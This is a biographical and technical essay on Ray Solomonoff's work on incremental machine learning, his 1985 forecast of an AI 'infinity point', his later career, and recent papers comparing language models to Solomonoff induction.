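Solomonoff proposed changing the probabilities. If the machine learns from each solution, the programs it needs next become more probable and their jump sizes shrink.

Solomonoff gave a small example in *The Application of Algorithmic Probability to Problems in Artificial Intelligence*, a conference paper published in 1986. The machine is given lines such as "35, 41, + : 76" and has to work out how the number after the colon depends on the rest. It builds programs from seven symbols, three for the items before the colon and four for the arithmetic operations. The right program here is "first item, second item, add". If all seven symbols are equally probable, this program has probability 1/7 × 1/7 × 1/7, or 1/343.

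After many such lines, the machine learns that solutions nearly always begin with the first item and then the second. Only the operation is still uncertain, so if all four are equally common, the program's probability rises to about 1/4. The machine then learns that the sign in the question predicts the operation, and the probability approaches 1. The jump size has now fallen from 343 times the program's running time to little more than the running time.

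Solomonoff described this updating as compression. After solving a problem, the machine looks for a joint description of its old knowledge and the new solution that is shorter than the two separate descriptions. He compared this to Kepler's laws, which condensed Tycho Brahe's observations of the planets. Finding a short description within a time limit is one of the problems the system is meant to solve. He planned for a person to do the updating at first and for the machine to take over once it had learned enough.

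In *Algorithmic Probability, Heuristic Programming and AGI*, a paper he finished in 2009 for a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), Solomonoff calculated how much compression could shorten a search. He supposed that a solution takes a millionth of a second to test and has probability 10^(−16). The search would take 10^10 seconds, which he rounded to 330 years. If compression halves the length of the solution's description, the probability rises to its square root, 10^(−8), and the search takes 100 seconds.

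This result was calculated, not tested by experiment, and it depends on the compression ratio. As evidence, he cited a recent text compressor that had shrunk a file of program code by a factor of 6.33. Much of that came from shortening long function names, which doesn't help in finding programs, and he guessed that a factor of more than two would remain. He also noted that such ratios come from long files, so the machine would need long training before the full benefit appeared.

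### The teacher's part

Solomonoff had pointed out in 1956 that a machine that learns only from problems it has solved needs a training sequence of problems it can solve. At the time he could speak only loosely of the "logical jumps" involved, but the conceptual jump size let a teacher calculate them. The teacher divides the time the machine needs to test a known solution by the probability the machine currently assigns to that solution. The result is an upper estimate, because the machine may find a better solution first.

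Suppose a problem needs two new ideas, each with probability 1/1,000. Finding both at once has probability one in a million, so the search takes about a million times as long as running the solution. If the teacher first sets a problem that needs only one of the ideas, the machine finds it in about a thousand running times. If that idea then has probability 1/2, the full problem takes about two thousand more, which makes the total search more than three hundred times shorter than it would be without the extra lesson.

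In the 2010 paper, Solomonoff explained how to design such lessons backwards. The teacher starts with a hard problem, writes its solution as a function, splits the function into simpler ones, and makes up problems that each of those would solve. The teacher keeps splitting until only the machine's built-in operations remain, then gives the machine the problems in reverse order. Where the teacher can't find a small enough step, Solomonoff allowed for programming the missing function directly, which he called "a bit of 'Brain Surgery'". He expected that the machine would eventually become too complicated for anyone to calculate its jump sizes. The teacher would then have to infer what it knew from the problems it found hard, as with a human pupil.

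By 1989 his research focused mainly on designing these sequences, according to the abstract of a paper he gave that year in Tel Aviv. He hoped they would produce expert systems (programs that imitate a specialist's judgement) without the usual failures outside a narrow field. He repeatedly warned that the purpose of the early lessons was to put knowledge into the machine. If researchers used faster computers to solve hard problems on a badly taught machine, he wrote, they were demonstrating progress in hardware.

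### The 1984 panel and the 1985 workshop

Probability was unpopular in artificial intelligence while Solomonoff was developing these ideas. According to Parsons's *Uncertainty in artificial intelligence*, the mainstream opinion at the time was that probabilistic methods needed too much computation and data for realistic applications. In 1984 the annual conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), in Austin, Texas, held a panel on how programs should represent uncertainty. Grace Solomonoff's biography quotes a description of the panel from the programme note for a workshop held the next year. According to the note, some speakers wanted more than one number to represent uncertainty, and others wanted no numbers at all. Everyone on the panel thought probability misguided or inadequate except Judea Pearl, who the note says mounted "a valiant rearguard defense".

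Solomonoff told the story differently in his 2003 Kolmogorov Lecture, saying that the meeting voted that probability was in no way relevant to artificial intelligence. The blog post *Funny AI history fact* (2007) reproduces the passage. The programme note is much closer to the event and mentions only agreement among the panellists, so there was probably no formal vote. The note is hardly neutral, though, since its writers say they organised the workshop out of outrage at the panel.

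The workshop took place in Los Angeles on July 10–12, 1985, according to Kanal and Lemmer's record of its proceedings. Solomonoff called it a "guerrilla workshop", and it became an annual conference. The argument at the time was largely about how a program should represent uncertain facts. Cheeseman (1985) argued in *In Defense of Probability* that probability was enough and the many new schemes were unnecessary. Solomonoff's paper, the one with the algebra example, used probability to decide what a program should try next. He thought researchers who avoided probabilities were throwing away information that could only speed up their searches.

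He also wanted to show that probabilities could express the kinds of knowledge that other researchers handled with special methods. One of his examples was a puzzle like those in intelligence tests. Three pictures each show a shape with an upside-down copy beside it. Of two candidates for a fourth picture, one also has an upside-down copy and the other has an ordinary copy. A single rule describes all four pictures if the upside-down candidate is added, but adding the other requires an extra rule and so a longer description. Solomonoff invented lengths for the shortest programs describing each set: 100, 103, 103 and 105 bits with the upside-down candidate, and 105, 107 and 108 bits with the other. Adding up 2^(−length) for each set makes the upside-down candidate about 30 times as probable. He acknowledged that a real answer would require writing the descriptions in machine code.

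### What he built and why he persisted

Solomonoff acknowledged in the workshop paper, "Very little has been programmed." The only program written specifically for the system compressed text by assigning new symbols to short sequences in it. He had also reworked, on paper, a well-known program by Patrick Winston that learned to recognise structures from examples and near misses. He reported that his version needed very little calculation, gave probabilities instead of a best guess, and could learn without the near misses.

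Twenty-five years later, his range of examples was still narrow. In the 2010 paper he wrote that he had mainly worked on elementary algebra, starting with evaluating expressions and solving simple equations. Gács and Vitányi point out that a programmer can put the rules of arithmetic directly into a machine. The examples could illustrate his teaching method, but they were therefore a weak test of whether it would work for knowledge that people can't write down.

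In the 1990s he started a company that applied his theory to predicting stock performance, but he dropped it because, he said, "convergence was not fast enough". The surviving accounts don't describe the method or the results, so the failure is weak evidence about algorithmic probability itself. Slow convergence is also compatible with the convergence theorem, which doesn't specify how soon predictions become good. Vitányi's obituary *Ray Solomonoff, Founding Father of Algorithmic Information Theory* (2010) adds that Solomonoff considered the methods of practical speech recognition misguided because they could have 2,000 adjustable parameters, though most of machine learning moved toward models with many of them.

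Other researchers made little use of Levin search. Grace Solomonoff suggests that Schmidhuber was perhaps the first to solve a problem by running a simple version of it, in the 1990s. In 2002 Schmidhuber introduced OOPS, a system that also reuses earlier solutions, and Ray Solomonoff thought it similar to his own in several ways. The version of OOPS he discussed adjusted its probabilities by counting how often each instruction had been useful, but he wanted the machine to also learn when each one was useful. In *Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI) Since 1987*, Schmidhuber (2026) classifies OOPS as a curriculum learning method, using the current term for teaching a machine with ordered problems.

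Gács and Vitányi wrote that this part of Solomonoff's work was central for him and that Levin search still seemed the best available way to approximate algorithmic probability. But his reports on learning contained no new theorems, and Gács and Vitányi, as mathematicians, did not feel able to judge them. They hoped that artificial intelligence researchers would review the work less superficially than they themselves had.

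Solomonoff remained confident. He compared approximating algorithmic probability to planning a salesman's route through many cities. Nobody knows how far a route is from the best one, but anyone can tell which of two routes is shorter, and people readily use the shorter one. He also thought it wasteful to keep only the best theory, because scientists often build new theories from parts of failed ones. His system would keep several solutions to each problem. With two solutions to each of ten problems, there are 2^10, or 1,024, ways to describe the whole set, and the system would predict from the shortest 30 or so.

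The 2010 paper concludes that Solomonoff had methods for designing training sequences, updating the probabilities and measuring learning, and that these were "adequate for designing a true AGI". If the machine failed to learn, either the jumps were too large or the updating had missed something useful, and the teacher could correct the fault. This is helpful advice for someone building such a machine, but it also means that no failure would count against the design. The updating was also far from finished, because Solomonoff could specify in theory how the machine should recognise useful functions and the conditions for using them, but had found no fast way to do it.

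## Views on AI's social effects, the Kolmogorov Award and the last years

Solomonoff's interest in the social effects of thinking machines went back to his student days in Chicago, where he was president of the university's science-fiction club. Grace Solomonoff writes that in his junior year he called for a conference of scientists on the possibilities and dangers of cybernetics, and that nobody responded. In an earlier version of her biography, *Events Foreseen; Ray Solmonoff and his Theory of Probabilistic Prediction* (2020), she writes that in about 1950 he tried and failed to bring together scientists interested in thinking machines, but she doesn't mention dangers. Both passages may describe the same attempt.

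Solomonoff returned to the subject in a 1967 report on induction. According to its abstract, the report compares supervising a very intelligent machine to dealing with an ambitious subordinate, and proposes a remedy in the machine's case. His main work on social effects came in 1985.

### The 1985 forecast

In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) divided the development of AI into seven milestones, the first of which had already passed.

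| Milestone | Content | Expected date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | The Dartmouth workshop | 1956 |
| B | A general theory of problem solving | 1 to 50 years after 1985, more probably 2 to 25 |
| C | A machine that can usefully work on improving itself | Perhaps 5 or 10 years after B |
| D | A machine that can read almost any English text and use the contents | Perhaps 5 or 10 years after B |
| E | Problem solving near the human level in the fields the machine is designed for | A few years after C and D |
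| F | Capacity near that of all computer scientists together | About 10 years after E |
| G | Capacity many times that of all computer scientists | About 11 years after F |

The milestones after B all depend on it, and he considered it the worst bottleneck. His more probable range for B puts Milestone E between the mid-1990s and the early 2020s. He complained that the commercial success of expert systems was drawing bright graduate students away from general theory. He thought learning was essential for Milestone D, because nobody could program every shade of meaning by hand. Language models learn English from examples, but from huge amounts of ordinary text rather than the graded lessons he had in mind.

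The step from F to G rests on a feedback loop. Computer scientists make computing cheaper, and cheaper computing buys more artificial computer scientists. Let *c* be the size of the whole community, human and artificial, and *x* the computing power that a dollar buys. Both equal 1 at the start. *R* is yearly spending, measured so that *R* = 1 would buy the equivalent of the human community in one year at the starting price. Then

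d*c*/d*t* = *R* × *x*

d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *A* × *c*

The first equation means that the community grows as fast as the money buys machines. The second makes the rate of progress proportional to the number of researchers. Solomonoff set *A* at 0.173, so that a community of size 1 halves the cost of computing every four years, as he thought was happening in 1985. A community of size 2 does it in two years. Together the equations give

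d*c*/d*t* = *A*(*c*² − 1)/2 + *R*

Once *c* is large, it grows at a rate roughly proportional to *c*², and each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings then fit into a finite time, just as the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 and so on never exceeds 2. Solomonoff called the date at which *c* becomes infinite the infinity point. If the cost of computing halved every four years regardless of the size of the community, *c* would grow exponentially and never become infinite.

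To estimate a date for the infinity point, he guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost ten million dollars in 1985. Ten thousand such machines, his stand-in for the computer science community, would cost 100 billion dollars then and 100 million forty years later. If ten million dollars a year were spent from that point, *R* would be 0.1 and the infinity point would come about 11 years later, in roughly 2036. It would take 4.6 years with ten times the spending and 21.5 years with a tenth of it. (An exact solution gives times about a tenth of a year shorter than his.) Most of the growth comes at the end. In the 11-year case, the community takes 5.3 years to double, 9.8 years to reach ten times its original size and 10.9 years to reach a hundred times.

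Solomonoff expected a growth factor of at least 100, not a literal infinity. He wrote that infinities in science usually mark the point where the equations break down. He thought the weak point in his forecast was the assumption that costs would keep falling, which had so far required a series of new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits. For technologies not yet discovered, he had only "a faith based on performance of the past".

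His second equation also leaves out diminishing returns, because it assumes that the same amount of research always produces the same percentage improvement. If each halving of cost took twice as much research as the last, the model would give ordinary exponential growth and no infinity point. It also leaves out the time needed to run experiments and build factories. It counts only hardware, so it applies only if someone has already worked out how to make a brain-sized computer do a scientist's job.

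In a set of afterthoughts, Solomonoff conceded that his price for brain-sized hardware might be 3 to 10 times too low. He thought this might be offset because matching the community might take much less hardware than ten thousand separate brains. Scientists can exchange ideas only through speech and writing, while the parts of one large machine can share everything in detail.

Markoff (2010), in *Ray Solomonoff, Pioneer in Artificial Intelligence, Dies at 83*, notes that Solomonoff's infinity point predates the 1993 essay in which the computer scientist Vernor Vinge predicted a "singularity". But Vinge had already used the word in a magazine in 1983, and the British mathematician I.J. Good had described an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. Solomonoff contributed a model for calculating when the infinity point would occur.

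### Living with a hundredfold science

Solomonoff expected Milestone G to bring more inventions than people could absorb. A scientific community a hundred times as large might produce in one year the equivalent of the previous century's work, which had included relativity, aeroplanes, lasers and digital computers. People had often used new technology badly even when it arrived slowly. His example was nuclear energy, which he thought had brought neither military security nor cheap electricity, even though people had had many years to consider how to use it.

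He suggested two ways for the machines to help. They could explain each new technology in terms that people understand, and if that proved impossible, he thought people "would be foolish indeed to use it in any way". They could also predict the results of social policies, though he cautioned that a public forecast can change people's behaviour and so make itself false or true. If a forecast that many people will be hurt and a forecast that nobody will be hurt would each come true once announced, accuracy can't decide between them, so Solomonoff proposed giving the machine ethical guidelines or letting a human intermediary choose. He also warned that people could get the answer they wanted by selecting the data, or bias it unintentionally by how they phrased the question.

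Both suggestions assume that the machines answer honestly. The 1985 paper doesn't consider a machine with aims of its own, although the 1967 comparison with ambitious subordinates comes close. The paper also doesn't discuss employment, even though Solomonoff predicted that artificial intelligence would eventually cost less than human intelligence and that copying a trained machine would cost very little.

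### The 2006 anniversary

In July 2006 Dartmouth College held a conference called AI@50 to mark fifty years since the workshop. According to the Foresight Institute's obituary of Solomonoff, five of the original participants came: Trenchard More, McCarthy, Minsky, Oliver Selfridge and Solomonoff. Solomonoff told the student newspaper that he often thought about a dark side of technology, which could make weapons easier to produce. According to the newspaper's report, which Grace Solomonoff quotes, he hoped that people would manage the dangers and that AI could "solve really hard problems we haven't solved", such as curing cancer or AIDS.

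Solomonoff was bolder in his talk at the conference than in the 1985 paper. By then he estimated that computing costs halved about every 18 months, and he believed that researchers understood machine learning well enough for AI to start shortening that time. He wrote in the abstract that he would be very surprised if the singularity took as long as 20 years. That period, counted from the talk, ended in July 2026 without a singularity. He declined to say what would follow the singularity, comparing the question to guessing what the universe was like before the Big Bang.

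Speakers at the conference also returned to the dispute between logic and probability. The mathematician David Mumford argued that probabilistic methods had displaced "brittle logic" over the previous fifty years. Eugene Charniak, who worked on language processing, agreed and said that statistics had taken over his field because it worked. Solomonoff had been in the small minority that favored probability in 1956 and again in the 1980s.

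### The Kolmogorov Award

Royal Holloway, a college of the University of London, invited Solomonoff to a colloquium on learning in 1998. According to *Lectures by Ray Solomonoff*, its Computer Learning Research Centre founded a lecture and medal in 2003 for the centenary of Kolmogorov's birth. Solomonoff was the first recipient and gave the inaugural lecture on February 27 of that year.

Royal Holloway gives the lecture's title as "A General System for Incremental Learning", with an abstract nearly identical to that of a December 2002 workshop report. The published lecture has a different title and covers probability more, so the college may have kept a description that he supplied in advance.

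In *The Universal Distribution and Machine Learning*, Solomonoff explained how he came to prove the convergence theorem. In 1968 he reviewed a paper by David Willis, who had made Solomonoff's system of induction rigorous. Solomonoff needed about six months to understand it. Willis had proved that the average ratio of the true probability to the estimated one approaches 1, but individual estimates could still be badly wrong. Solomonoff improved this to a bound on the total squared error. He recommended publishing Willis's paper without changes, but the two other reviewers had already rejected it because they thought it added little to Solomonoff's original work. Another journal published it two years later.

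The lecture's claim that the errors must fall faster than 1/*n*, where *n* is the length of the sequence, slightly overstates the theorem. The total error can be finite even if large errors occur late in a sequence, as long as they are rare enough.

Much of the rest defended algorithmic probability against the objections that it is incomputable and depends on the choice of machine. Solomonoff compared the exact distribution to √2, which no fraction equals but which people approximated long before they understood it. He admitted that the comparison is imperfect, because people can calculate how far a fraction is from √2 but not how far an approximation is from algorithmic probability. But he argued that a forecaster only needs to know how well the approximation predicts, which can be tested on data.

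Solomonoff also argued that nobody with finite computing power can be certain of having found the best theory, and that scientists who hope for a "Final Theory" will therefore be disappointed. He called this "a never ending source of joy in discovery".

Solomonoff argued that a person with no prior information would be as helpless as one without food, water or air. He suggested supplying this information through the choice of machine, by adding functions to the computer's instruction set, for example from C++ libraries or mathematical software. Predictions still converge if the machine is poorly chosen, but they do so slowly.

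Solomonoff then described his learning machine, contrasting it with Newell and Simon's General Problem Solver, a program from about 1960 that could not learn. If that program solved a problem with great difficulty one day, it would take just as long to solve the same problem the next day.

Solomonoff said he had been puzzled that Kolmogorov, who had put probability theory on an axiomatic basis, never applied description length to induction. Levin told him that induction was not then a "mathematical" problem. Solomonoff wasn't satisfied with this answer at first, but came to think that in 1965 there was no good definition of induction and no general test of how well a method performed.

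The published lecture lists him as a visiting professor at Royal Holloway, so the appointment dates from 2003 at the latest. He held it until his death.

### Last years and death

Solomonoff continued to lecture into his early eighties. He gave two lectures at MIT in January 2005. In February 2008 he was the keynote speaker at a computer science conference at Notre Dame University–Louaize in Lebanon, and he stayed on to give a short series of lectures. The university's *Invited Speakers* describes him as "the father of Algorithmic Information Theory".

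In late November 2009 he finished his last paper, on algorithmic probability and general problem solving, for a conference in Lugano the following March. He died on December 7, aged 83, after a brain aneurysm burst. Vitanyi says he died in Cambridge, Massachusetts, while Markoff, who learned the cause of death from Grace Solomonoff, says Boston. The AGI conference's *Ray Solomonoff* dates his death to November 30, but the conference's other death notice and the obituaries give December 7.

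The organisers dedicated the Lugano conference to his memory, and Marcus Hutter, a leading theorist of algorithmic probability, presented the paper. Gács and Vitányi remarked that it was unusual for a productive major scientist to have no regular employment, and called him the happiest and most inquisitive older person they knew. Levin predicted that Solomonoff's ideas would become more influential.

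A memorial conference took place in Melbourne from November 30 to December 2, 2011, the year he would have turned 85. David Dowe of Monash University edited the proceedings, which Springer published in 2013. They include an early version of Grace Solomonoff's biography.

### Language models and algorithmic probability

Since then, some researchers have used algorithmic probability to explain large language models, neural networks that predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. In May 2025, Wan and Mei presented two theorems connecting these models to algorithmic probability in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*.

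Wan and Mei's construction relies on the link between prediction and compression. Arithmetic coding stores a text to which a model gives probability *P* in about −log₂ *P* bits, so better predictions make shorter files. Wan and Mei build programs from the compressed form of a text *x*, the number of steps needed to decode it, and a random seed with which the model writes a continuation. They add up 2^(−length) over all possible seeds. These programs are only some of those that print *x*, so the total can't exceed M(*x*), the algorithmic probability of *x*. Their first theorem is that training makes the compressed text shorter and so raises the total towards M(*x*).

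The second concerns prediction. For a long text, Wan and Mei calculate that the ratio of two such totals, one with the next token and one without, is approximately the language model's probability for that token multiplied by an extra factor. This factor is the same for every token, so it cancels when the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1.

The first theorem leaves the model's weights out of the program length by building them into the universal machine. This is valid because any universal machine will do, but it resembles the machine that prints *Hamlet* from the input 1. A model with three billion 16-bit weights puts 48 billion bits of learned information into the machine, and the invariance theorem then allows an enormous difference between that machine and an ordinary one. The first theorem also gives only a lower bound. Training raises this bound, but the proof does not show how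 much of the gap to M(*x*) remains.

The second theorem has a larger gap. Wan and Mei assume that the ratio of their totals approximates the ratio of the true values of M, which doesn't follow from having a lower bound on each value. The part they calculate holds for any model that gives probabilities to tokens, even an untrained one. They have therefore proved that one can write a language model's predictions in the form of Solomonoff's formula, using a restricted set of programs, but not that these predictions are close to Solomonoff's.

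They also gave four models ten worked examples each before asking them to classify text messages, emotions or news articles. In all 12 comparisons, examples whose correct label the model had given a low probability worked better than high-probability ones, by between 0.1 and 13.5 percentage points. The experiment is weak evidence for this theory, because the results don't include randomly chosen examples and many theories of learning would predict that hard examples teach more.

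Wan and Mei also do not show that Solomonoff influenced the people who designed language models. They cite his 1960 and 1964 work for its theory, and a mathematical resemblance could exist even if no designer had read him.

Later work is divided on whether large language models can be compared to Solomonoff's method. The title of *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) rejects the comparison. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) treats the method as a useful starting point for studying transformers, the type of network behind most language models, but finds no general mathematical equivalence.

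*Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) examines how much of the convergence theorem's guarantee still holds for an approximation. The ideal predictor averages over many possible sources of data, each with a prior weight *w*, and its total squared error grows only with the logarithm of 1/*w*. If another predictor differs from the ideal one by at most η, on a standard measure of distance between probability distributions, its total error is still finite, but the extra error can be as large as η/*w*, apart from a constant factor. For a source with a prior weight of one in a million, the logarithm is about 14, while the extra error can be of the order of 10,000 even when η is only 0.01. An approximation that is very good on average can therefore still do badly on sources with little prior weight.
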